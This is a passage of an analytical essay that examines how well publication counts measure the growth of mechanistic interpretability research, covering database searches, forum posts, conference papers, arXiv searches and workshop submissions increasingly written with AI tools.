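A database search can miss mechanistic interpretability work for two reasons. Some of it appears in forum posts that the database doesn't contain, so the analyst has to add another source. Some papers are in the database but don't use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Adding words such as "circuit" or "superposition" to the query may find them, but both words are also common in physics and engineering, so the search would return more irrelevant papers.

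In a 2020 post, a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a method for seeing how a language model's prediction develops from layer to layer. Researchers soon applied it to many models. A database search can find their papers but will probably miss the original post.

Publication counts also missed less mechanistic work over time. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared most of it on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely put it on arXiv. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared that the findings would help others build dangerous AI. An April 2023 LessWrong post titled *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* drew 41 comments.

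When these researchers began submitting more of their work to conferences, a larger share of it could appear in databases. The increase from 3 papers to 23 therefore probably overstates how fast the research grew.

Searches for "mechanistic interpretability" can match unrelated papers because "mechanistic" has an older meaning in biology, medicine and engineering, where a mechanistic model represents the process that produces a result. A pharmacologist might praise an equation for its "mechanistic interpretability" because each term stands for a step in how the body absorbs a drug. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's first, rough search of Web of Science combined the phrase with "machine learning" and returned isolated works from as early as 2010. Olah and colleagues didn't start their series on circuits until 2020, so the oldest matches probably use the words in another sense.

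Which of the two problems is worse depends on the database. In PubMed, where most results concerned medicine, the bigger problem was that the results were too broad. In Web of Science, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judged the results accurate but sparse, so the main problem was that relevant work was left out. Even there, one irrelevant paper among the three from 2022 would have made up a third of that year's count.

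Small changes in search wording also affect the counts. A Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning" returned five papers from 2024, two from 2023 and one from 2022.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's figures are not fully consistent. They report that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" on 17 April 2025 returned 24 papers, apparently for all years. But their yearly figures for 2022 to 2024 add up to 35, including 23 for 2024.

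The searches may have taken place on different days, since Kowalska and Kwaśnicka date some of their other Web of Science figures to 8 May 2025. Newly added records are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the database would have had to gain at least 11 matching papers from earlier years in three weeks. The two searches may also have used different filters or covered different parts of Web of Science.

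The figure of 23 for 2024 also appears twice, once for the phrase alone and once for the phrase together with "machine learning". Both can be correct if all 23 papers also mention machine learning, but one may be a copying error. The counts are enough to show that few papers in Web of Science used the phrase before 2024, but they are too small and inconsistent to support a precise growth rate.

### How many forum posts there were

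LessWrong's page on interpretability gives no yearly totals, but it dates every post. The table shows the years of the first 343 posts listed, alongside the Web of Science counts. Of those 343 posts, 81 date from before 2020 or after 2024.

| Year | LessWrong posts about interpretability, among the first 343 listed | Web of Science papers with "mechanistic interpretability" |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | – |
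| 2021 | 18 | – |
| 2022 | 61 | 3 |
| 2023 | 102 | 9 |
| 2024 | 73 | 23 |

The forum figures are minimums because they cover only part of the full list. The page sorts posts by relevance, which may favour some years, so the drop in 2024 is poor evidence that people were writing less about interpretability. The rise from 18 posts in 2021 to 61 in 2022 is more convincing because it is so large, though the sorting could have exaggerated it.

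The Alignment Forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* listed 400 posts by autumn 2025. Adding them to LessWrong's total would count many posts twice. The top 15 posts on the Alignment Forum's list all appear on LessWrong too.

LessWrong was also getting more posts about AI in general. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post about the forum's changing subject matter, reports that the number of AI posts jumped in April 2022 while most other subjects held steady. Of the 61 interpretability posts from 2022 in the table, 57 date from April or later. Interpretability posts may simply have increased along with other AI posts. Dividing each month's count of interpretability posts by its count of AI posts would show whether interpretability's share rose.

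The tag also covers much more than mechanistic interpretability. Only nine of the 61 titles from 2022 mention mechanistic interpretability, sometimes as "MI", and Neel Nanda wrote or co-wrote eight of those posts. Counting only those nine posts narrows the gap with Web of Science, which had three papers. However, a title search would miss *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*, which Daniel Filan posted in July 2018, almost two years before *Zoom In*.

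### Why a post is not equivalent to a paper

Posts vary far more than papers in length and purpose. LessWrong's list includes a 102-minute read that summarises 70 papers, a one-minute update on sparse autoencoders, a job advertisement and a question about whether anyone can "MRI a deep learning model". Some entries only link to work elsewhere, such as the one for *Toy Models of Superposition*, which links to the paper on Anthropic's website. Counting all of these equally would make the forum literature look much bigger than it was.

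One author can also raise the total by splitting a piece of work into several posts. Nanda published a guide to 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability as ten posts, four in the last days of 2022 and six in January 2023. On 29 March 2023, Nanda published three posts about a single study of a network trained on the board game Othello. A journal would probably have published each project as a single article.

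Company websites pose a similar problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) collect short notes from its interpretability team, which asks readers to treat them like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The team expected to develop some of the ideas into papers but probably never to write up others. A count that includes the notes would therefore count a result twice if it later appeared in a paper, while a count that excludes them would miss the results that never did.

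Drafts that later become papers are the clearest source of double counting. The work by Huben and colleagues on sparse autoencoders accounts for at least seven records. Smith and Cunningham published three posts in July 2023 that appear to report early results from the project. The arXiv preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and a forum announcement followed in September. The NeurIPS website lists the paper for 2023, and the proceedings of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, include it for 2024.

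Software might fail to merge these records. The September forum post has "Directions" in its title where the paper has "Features", so matching by title would treat the post as separate work. The ICLR proceedings list Robert Huben as first author, while Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the same paper with Cunningham first, so matching by first author could count the paper twice.

The year a project is assigned to also depends on which version is counted. Nanda and Lieberum's work on grokking appeared as a forum post in 2022 and as a paper in 2023. Moving one project by a year would hardly change the count for explainable AI, but it matters for mechanistic interpretability, where Web of Science has only three papers for 2022 and nine for 2023.

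A fairer comparison would count projects, date each by its first public result, and leave out advertisements, questions and links. Someone would have to read the posts, because titles and tags do not reliably distinguish a new result from a comment on an old one. Even this method would miss work that researchers shared only in private chat groups or at closed workshops.

### The dispute over the name

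Researchers also disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability was a new field in 2020. Much of the criticism comes from people who were already studying the internals of language models. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and by then they were using probes, examining attention and looking for neurons that tracked grammar or sentiment. They think newcomers from AI safety were rediscovering this work under another name.

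The way activation patching was credited supports their complaint. This technique copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited it to a paper from that year, although two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials often began their history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer might never learn of the earlier studies. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research.

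Mechanistic researchers defend the separate name by pointing to their aim. A probe might show that a model's activity contains information about grammar, but not how the model computes or uses that information. Elhage and colleagues wanted to recover the computation itself, much like recovering a program's source code. Nanda made the same comparison in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, but called the definition "annoyingly fuzzy". Bereska and Gavves say the field differs mainly in its ambition to reverse-engineer whole models and its strong focus on AI safety.

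In 2020 most interpretability research on image models produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Olah has said that he chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to separate the study of circuits from that work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the approach was new in computer vision. When its followers turned to language models in 2021, other researchers in that field already had similar goals and methods.

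The critics are right that several of the methods had clear precedents, but the early circuits work did differ from much of what came before in aiming to recover whole algorithms. That distinction has since weakened, as mechanistic researchers have taken up saliency methods again and many papers labeled "mechanistic interpretability" don't try to reverse-engineer a whole computation.

Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". Two concern methods and cover either research that gives a causal account of a model's internal workings or any study of those internals. The other two are cultural and cover either research from the mechanistic interpretability community or any interpretability research, especially on language models. The table applies these meanings to four kinds of work.

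| Work | Causal account of internals | Any study of internals | From the mechanistic community | Any interpretability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on induction heads, 2022 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| First uses of activation patching, 2020 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Early probing of language models, 2016–2017 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tests that compare only inputs and outputs | no | no | no | yes |

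Under the second definition, the field was already active in 2016. Under the third, it began around 2020, but no database query can apply that definition because it depends on who the authors are and how they entered the subject. Saphra and Wiegreffe classified papers using knowledge of the lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks.

They also argue that researchers had practical reasons to adopt the label. Charities had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were eager to work on it. By 2024 many language-processing researchers were using the term for their own work. A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka thought academics had still not widely adopted it. Both accounts could be right if use of the term was spreading quickly from a low base, as the Web of Science counts suggest.

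The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" was also widening. *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, a LessWrong post for newcomers reading older work, explains that "mech interp" once meant reverse-engineering a network's mechanisms. The post's author thinks it now covers any technique that uses a model's internals to understand its behaviour, and that people call the older goal "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. One commenter objected to using the term for probes that reveal nothing about mechanisms. If the author is right, later counts of the phrase include research that few people would have called mechanistic in 2022.

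## 2023 to 2026: circuits and sparse autoencoders reach arXiv and the main conferences

Mechanistic interpretability was rare at the main AI conferences in 2023 but had become a small, regular subject by 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban found 13 papers on it in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Their count doubled about every eight months on average, roughly as fast as the Web of Science count, which rose from 3 papers in 2022 to 23 in 2024.

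### Growth at five conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban's data cover 80,814 papers accepted from 2017 to 2025 by ACL, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conference CVPR.

| Conference | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 | Growth 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 357 | 3,113 | 4,547 | 12.7 times |
| CVPR | 780 | 2,352 | 2,862 | 3.7 times |
| ICLR | 198 | 1,573 | 3,703 | 18.7 times |
| ICML | 431 | 1,865 | 3,402 | 7.9 times |
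| NeurIPS | 679 | 3,218 | 5,286 | 7.8 times |
| All five | 2,445 | 12,121 | 19,800 | 8.1 times |

The combined total grew by 29.9% a year, doubling about every 2.7 years. Mechanistic interpretability grew much faster, so its share of the papers rose:

share in 2023 = 13 / 12,121 ≈ 0.11%

share in 2025 = 100 / 19,800 ≈ 0.51%

From 2023 to 2025, the number of papers grew by a factor of 7.7 and the share by a factor of 4.7. If the share had stayed at its 2023 level, the subject would have had about 21 papers in 2025, so the growth of the conferences accounts for only eight of the 87 additional papers. The subject was still small in 2025 compared with "large language models", a label that had about 1,296 papers. "Interpretability" is twelfth in Khanbayov and Kurban's popularity ranking, but "mechanistic interpretability" is not in the top 20.

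The ACL totals look too high. Khanbayov and Kurban write that they included only main-track papers, but their ACL figures for 2018 to 2023 add up to 9,997. Mosbach and colleagues had 9,248 papers for ACL and EMNLP together over the same years. The ACL data may include some workshop or Findings papers. But excluding ACL would lower the growth in share only from 4.7 to 4.5 times.

The relative sizes of the conferences also changed. Between 2023 and 2025, ICLR more than doubled in size, while CVPR grew by 22%. Mechanistic interpretability papers appeared at three of the five conferences in 2025. If those were ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the topic's share of papers there rose by a factor of 4.1.

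A larger uncertainty comes from how Khanbayov and Kurban assigned topics. They used KeyBERT, a program that picks out the phrases closest in meaning to a text as a whole. They ran it on titles and, where available, authors' keywords, then merged different forms of the same term. This method would probably miss a paper that traces a circuit but doesn't have "mechanistic interpretability" in its title or keywords.

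Some of the growth could therefore come from authors adding the phrase to work they would have done anyway. But they don't seem to have simply swapped one keyword for another, because the number of papers labelled "interpretability" also grew, to 4.4 times its 2022 level.

### A rule for predicting surges

Khanbayov and Kurban argue that many AI topics stay marginal for years and then surge at several conferences within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Papers on that topic rose steadily from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold increase, only slightly more than the growth of the conferences.

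They then looked for warning signs that a topic was about to surge. Their rule flags a topic if it meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers in a year within the previous three years.
- Its yearly count grew at least 2.5 times in one of the last two yearly intervals.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the current year.

To test the rule, they applied it to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which ones at least tripled by 2025.

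| | Tripled by 2025 | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

The rule flagged 71 topics, of which 19 tripled, a precision of 27%. Those 19 were 63% of all the topics that tripled, which is the rule's recall. Only 13.5% of all topics tripled, so 71 picked at random would have included about ten that did. The other 52 flagged topics did not triple. Federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on many separate devices, peaked at 2.5 times its 2022 count.

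Measuring each topic against its own 2022 count doesn't remove the effect of the field's overall growth, though Khanbayov and Kurban write that it does. The five conferences together published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic's paper count could triple over that period while its share rose by only about a third.

The test was also not fully independent of its outcome. Khanbayov and Kurban set the numerical thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after studying topics that had already surged, including large language models, whose surge began in 2023, during the test period.

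The rule missed "interpretability", even though its count more than quadrupled, because the word was already in the data before 2020 and so failed the first condition. The rule missed "generative models", which grew 4.8 times, for the same reason.

"Mechanistic interpretability" met all four conditions in 2025, when the rule flagged 126 topics. It counted as new because the phrase had only recently appeared at these conferences, although researchers had been publishing on circuits since 2020 and on the internals of language models for longer. The newness condition tests the age of a label, which can differ greatly from the age of the research, so the rule would have missed this work if researchers had kept calling it all "interpretability".

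### Safety papers at three conferences

Software can also classify papers by what their abstracts describe, which makes the count less dependent on a particular phrase. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and XAI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

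| Year | Papers on AI safety | As a share of all accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The post also counts 954 safety papers for 2026, including only those whose full text its authors could retrieve. Many of the missing papers had been retitled before publication.

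Khanbayov and Kurban's data agree with the totals of accepted papers for the same three conferences to within about 1% in every year except 2021, when they differ by about 7%. This makes it more likely that the problem with the ACL figures is confined to ACL.

Interpretability is the largest of the 17 subjects, with 657 papers, or 28% of all safety papers. In 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail. The count leaves out some interpretability research at these conferences, because the classifier had a separate class for XAI. A paper on identifying the pixels that influenced an image classifier would probably count as XAI, while a paper on finding signs of deception inside a language model would count as safety. Many papers fall between these examples, and the post describes the boundary as fuzzy.

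The post doesn't give an error rate for the classifier. Wrongly labelling just one paper in 300 as safety research could have produced all nine safety papers in 2019, so the reported 25-fold rise in share since then is uncertain. Errors that small could not explain the rise from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026.

Changes in how researchers write abstracts could have affected the count in any year. If they began to mention AI safety as a motivation for work they were already doing, a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts would label more papers as safety research.

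Most of the growth came from researchers outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. The post reports a search of the papers for links to a list of these organisations and funders. The search found links in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. The post estimates that the search missed about 10% of the links.

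Anthropic published much of the early work on circuits and sparse autoencoders, but it appears on only 51 of the safety papers, compared with 107 for Google DeepMind. This may be partly because Anthropic often publishes on its own website. According to the post, the count leaves out workshops, preprints and blogs, so it is better evidence of how safety research entered mainstream AI than of the size of the whole field.

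### A forecast of 300 to 500 papers

Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach 300 to 500 papers a year at the five conferences by 2027. They reason that demand will keep growing steadily as models become more powerful and the need to understand them increases. The rule only flags topics, so this forecast rests on their judgement about demand.

To match the forecast, the count would have to grow by 73% to 124% a year from 100 papers in 2025. That would be a marked slowdown from 2023 to 2025, when it grew by an average of 177% a year. At the earlier pace, there would be about 770 papers in 2027.

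Only 27% of the topics the rule flagged tripled within three years, and mechanistic interpretability would have to triple within two to reach 300 papers by 2027. But it had grown 3.7 times in the last year, well above the rule's threshold of 2.5 times. Khanbayov and Kurban do not report how often topics growing that fast went on to triple.

The conferences have also been growing faster. ICLR and ICML accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, 69% more than the 7,105 in Khanbayov and Kurban's data for 2025. The table shows what would happen if all five conferences grew that much in 2026 and then returned to their long-run rate of 30%.

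| Assumption | Papers in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Share stays at 0.51%, conferences grow 30% a year | 169 |
| Share stays at 0.51%, conferences grow 69% and then 30% | 219 |
| Count keeps growing at its 2023–2025 pace | 769 |

In the second case, the share would have to rise by about 37% to reach 300 papers, the lower end of the forecast, which looks achievable. To reach 500, the upper end, the share would have to more than double, growing by about 51% a year. That is less than half its growth rate of about 117% a year from 2023 to 2025.

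To be on course for 300 to 500, the five conferences would need about 170 to 220 papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" in 2026. The safety-paper count offers only indirect evidence of this. If 28% of safety papers in each recent year were on interpretability, there were about 210 safety papers on interpretability in 2025 and 280 at ICLR and ICML alone in 2026. Those figures cover a broader subject, so a count based on them would reach 300 sooner than a count of papers with the label.

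### Searching arXiv by method and by field

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a LessWrong post with data up to June 2026, gives yearly arXiv counts for a combined search on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing. The search covers titles and abstracts in certain subject categories and dates each paper by its submission.

| Year | Papers | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | – |
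| 2021 | 69 | 103% |
| 2022 | 81 | 17% |
| 2023 | 125 | 54% |
| 2024 | 257 | 106% |
| 2025 | 657 | 156% |

The 2025 figure equals the number of interpretability papers in the safety count only by coincidence. From 2023 to 2025 the arXiv count doubled about every ten months, a little more slowly than the conference count.

An earlier version of the search included the word "interpretability" on its own, which matched papers from almost all of machine learning. Removing it cut the count severalfold. According to the post, the shape of the curve is more informative than the absolute numbers, though the shape also depends on the search terms. Including a newly coined term makes the curve steeper because it adds papers only in recent years.

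Much of the rise reflects a wider increase in AI safety research. The post also reports an arXiv search for safety papers in general, which found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, nearly 11 times as many. The number of interpretability papers grew 9.5 times over the same period. Interpretability grew more slowly than safety until 2023 and faster afterwards, growing 5.3 times from 2023 to 2025 while safety grew 4.3 times.

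The combined search mixes terms that became common at different times. In 2020, few papers used the name "mechanistic interpretability", and sparse autoencoders were not yet a common tool for studying language models, so most of that year's 34 papers were probably about probing. A search for sparse autoencoders alone would show a later and steeper rise.

Suppose that papers on probing increase from 80 to 120 in two years while papers on sparse autoencoders increase from 5 to 200. A search for sparse autoencoders would show a 40-fold rise, but a search for papers on either topic would show a rise from 85 to 320, which is less than fourfold.

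The literature on sparse autoencoders is recent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), covers 138 studies: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They started with 199 records from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology, then removed duplicates and papers outside their scope.

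Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that these figures describe their collection, not the growth of publications. They searched mainly for work from 2024 to 2026, which helps explain why there is only one study from 2023. They also date each study by the version they cite, so a preprint later published at a conference counts towards the conference year. The paper by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues appeared on arXiv in September 2023, but the survey cites it as a 2024 paper.

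The survey is more useful for showing how the subject changed. It includes 5 studies mainly about the design of sparse autoencoders from 2024, 12 from 2025 and 10 from the part of 2026 it covers. Studies of speech, images and other non-text data went from none in 2024 to one in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Researchers seem to be applying the method to new areas, as they did earlier with SHAP, though the survey's choice of studies could exaggerate the change.

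| Source | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | field name as a topic label at five conferences | 13 | 27 | 100 | 7.7 times |
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | field name, sparse autoencoders or probing on arXiv | 125 | 257 | 657 | 5.3 times |
| Lamsiyah and colleagues | selected studies of sparse autoencoders | 1 | 18 | 53 | 53 times |
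| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | all safety papers at three conferences | 101 | 370 | 744 | 7.4 times |

The survey's 53-fold growth is mostly a result of starting from a single study in 2023, so it is a poor measure of the pace of research. The other counts also show fast growth, but the arXiv count for 2025 is more than six times the conference count because it includes unpublished papers and uses more search terms.

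Counting papers by method name has other problems. An arXiv search for "sparse autoencoder" would find earlier, unrelated uses of the name. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a 2018 study of sparse sentence representations as a forerunner, and an analyst would have to decide whether to count it. Method names can go out of use while the research continues. Some researchers now use transcoders, which approximate what a part of the model computes from its input instead of reproducing its activity. A search for sparse autoencoders would miss a paper that mentions only transcoders.

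Searching for "circuit" is harder still, because even a search limited to machine learning returns papers that use machine learning to design electronic chips. "Circuit discovery" or "transformer circuits" would be more precise but miss many papers. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a study in the survey, has neither phrase in its title, nor does it have "sparse autoencoder" or "mechanistic interpretability" there. To get a reliable yearly count of circuits research, an analyst would have to read the abstracts.

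### A collection of 13,000 studies

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, describe a far larger collection of about 13,000 papers and research blogs. They built it for an AI system that proposes hypotheses about how models work and runs experiments to test them. They took most of the records from OpenAlex and added blog posts, mainly from Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire.

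Wang and colleagues merged duplicates and removed documents that were not in English or had too little text. A language model then labelled each document by subject, setting and method of analysis. Three people checked a random sample of 100 records and judged a little over 90% to be accurate. If 90% of the full collection were accurate, about 1,300 records would contain an error, though a wrong label would not necessarily make a paper irrelevant. Wang and colleagues used the mistakes to improve the instructions and reprocessed the affected records.

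The collection is more than ten times as large as the arXiv search, which found 1,223 papers from 2020 to 2025. OpenAlex covers journals and conferences as well as preprints, and the collection is not limited to those six years. Its definition is also much wider, since Wang and colleagues describe the contents as studies of "AI mechanisms" and sort methods into 11 families. The table compares seven of these families with the narrower idea of reverse-engineering a model's computations.

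| Method | What it does | Does it aim to recover a computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | finds connected parts that together reproduce a behaviour | yes |
| Causal attribution | changes or removes internal activity and measures the effect | often |
| Dictionary learning, including sparse autoencoders | breaks internal activity into features | sometimes |
| Probing | tests what information internal activity contains | no |
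| Steering | changes behaviour by adding to a model's internal activity | no |
| Gradient methods | rank inputs or internal parts by how strongly they affect the output | no |
| SHAP | scores how much each input contributed to an output | no |

The inclusion of SHAP, a standard method in explainable AI, shows most clearly how wide the definition is. Wang and colleagues themselves describe SHAP as evidence about inputs that complements methods for studying internal mechanisms. If their collection includes many papers that use SHAP, it overlaps heavily with the explainable AI literature, and its size is weak evidence of how much circuits research exists.

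A wide definition makes sense for their purpose because a missing paper could deprive the system of a useful idea, while an irrelevant one does little harm. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers often describe closely related mechanisms in different words, so a keyword search would miss the connection. In their tests, the system's hypotheses covered a narrower range of ideas without the collection.

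The labels could also help produce the missing counts by method. Counting the records labelled "circuit discovery" and "sparse autoencoder" for each year would give a separate curve for each method, without the papers on electronics. Checking a sample from every year would show whether the language model labelled older papers, written before these terms were common, as reliably as recent ones.

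## 2024 to 2026: workshop submissions and AI-written papers

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. By then AI tools could run experiments and write up the results, so some of the 2026 submissions probably took much less work than a paper had in 2024. The workshop totals include all submissions, whereas the counts for the main conferences include only accepted papers.

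Andy Arditi, Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, the workshop's programme chairs, analysed the submissions to all three editions in 2026.

| Edition | Submissions | Solo-authored | First author led more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, July 2024 | 143 | about 9% | about 6% |
| NeurIPS, December 2025 | 320 | – | – |
| ICML, July 2026 | 801 | 24% | 19% |

Over the 24 months from the first edition to the third:

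doubling time = 24 × ln 2 / ln(801 / 143) ≈ 9.7 months

Submissions doubled about every 15 months during the 17 months before the second edition, and about every five months during the seven months before the third. Measuring between submission deadlines is fairer, because authors had to finish their papers by then. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) set a deadline of 22 August for the NeurIPS edition, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) gives 8 May for the next. Those dates are eight and a half months apart, so the recent doubling time is a little over six months. The evidence of acceleration still comes from only one interval, between two different conferences.

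Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, according to Avasthi (2026), while submissions to the workshop grew 5.6-fold over nearly the same period. The workshop's growth is therefore poor evidence that mechanistic interpretability was growing faster than the rest of AI research, although the field's share of accepted papers at the main conferences did rise up to 2025.

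The workshop is also non-archival, so authors can present work there and still publish it elsewhere. The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research accepts such papers, according to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. Adding workshop submissions to a count of preprints or journal articles would therefore count some projects twice.

### Solo papers and repeat authors

About 13 submissions had a single author in 2024, compared with roughly 200 in 2026. Leaving them out of both years shows how much of the growth they could explain:

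2024 without solo papers = 143 − 13 = 130

2026 without solo papers = 801 − 200 = 601

growth without solo papers = 601 / 130 ≈ 4.6 times

The doubling time lengthens by only about a month, to 10.9 months. Solo papers make up about 187 of the 658 additional submissions, or 28%. Even if we discarded all the solo papers from 2026 as worthless and kept all those from 2024 as sound, the number of submissions would still have grown 4.2 times.

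This calculation bounds the contribution of the increase in solo papers and does not measure the effect of AI. Because some solo authors write without AI and teams can submit papers that are mostly AI-written, AI could have produced more or less than 28% of the increase.

Repeat submissions explain less of the growth than their rising share suggests. In 2026, about 152 submissions came from people who were first author on more than one. Each had between two and six, so there were between 26 and 76 of them. The other 649 submissions each had a different first author, which brings the total to roughly 675 to 725 first authors, compared with 136 to 138 in 2024. The number of first authors grew about fivefold, almost as much as the number of submissions.

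### What the detector measures

The chairs ran every submission through Pangram, a commercial program that looks for wording typical of AI models. They followed a method that NeurIPS (2026) had used on its position papers, which argue for a view. Pangram divides a paper into chunks of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a chunk if the probability is above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of chunks it flags. A paper can therefore score 100% even if AI did not write every sentence.

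Scores depend heavily on chunk length. When NeurIPS shortened the chunks to about 100 words, the share of position papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Part of that fall came from lower recall. All ten test papers written by ChatGPT scored at least 90% with the longer chunks, but only seven did with the shorter ones.

The chairs found that AI-written text had become more common across the workshop's editions. NeurIPS found the same trend in two of its own tracks. For comparison, it tested papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

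| Papers | Scoring at least 50% | Scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The 159 FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT, and none scored 50% or more, so it is unlikely that Pangram was just misclassifying academic prose as AI output.

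*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested the same version of Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. It missed 6.5% of abstracts rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that came out after the workshop's 2026 deadline. The study did not include rewrites by Anthropic's Claude models, so the miss rate for papers written with Claude is unknown.

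The low rate of false alarms therefore makes comparisons between years look more reliable than they are. If authors switch to a model that Pangram recognises more easily, the share of flagged papers will rise even if AI use does not. Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026, so anyone extending the analysis to a later edition will need to rescore the older papers.

Pangram also measures only the writing, so a paper drafted by a chatbot could get a high score even if a researcher spent a year on the experiments. If an AI agent did all the research and a person wrote it up by hand, the paper could score zero.

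Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the chunks as AI-written in over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop had chosen for distinction. It flagged a much larger share of the text in rejected and desk-rejected papers, and other accepted papers fell in between.

The result for desk rejections is partly circular, because the chairs used Pangram to find suspicious abstracts. They used a second program to find invented references, and one of the chairs then read each paper that either program had flagged. They rejected 59 of the 801 submissions (7%) without review, but only for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly fabricated references, so that figure is not an estimate of how many papers AI wrote. Some reviewers of the remaining papers may have marked down prose that sounded like a chatbot, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that the research was worse.

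### More researchers or cheaper manuscripts

The growth may mean that more people were doing real research on mechanistic interpretability. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the workshop's NeurIPS 2025 edition attracted more than 600 attendees, and AI cannot inflate attendance as it can inflate submissions. The fivefold rise in first authors also fits this explanation. ICLR notes that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could contribute substantially to it.

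The other possible explanation is that manuscripts had become easier to produce. Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors both made up a growing share of submissions, and both had more AI-written text than average. Submissions also grew faster before the 2026 edition, as coding agents were becoming capable of running experiments. ICLR reports a similar problem at its main conference, where about 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author qualified to review. Some of these were excellent, but ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among their authors.

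Both readings are probably partly true, and AI can also help a good researcher finish more good papers. Telling the two readings apart requires measures harder to inflate than submission counts.

Counting only accepted papers filters out much of the weakest work, but reviewers are using AI too. In 2024, almost every review read as human-written. By 2026, Pangram flagged at least one chunk in half of the reviews and the full text of 17%. Heavily AI-written papers averaged 3.82 in AI-written reviews and 3.08 in human-written ones. On 24 papers with both kinds of review, scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher. Acceptance is still a useful filter, since heavily AI-written papers were much less likely to be accepted, but it may weaken as more reviewers rely on AI.

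Space also limits how many papers are accepted. The 2026 edition had room for about 200 posters at the venue, and the chairs created a virtual category for other papers that met their standard. The number accepted in 2026 is therefore not directly comparable with the numbers for earlier editions.

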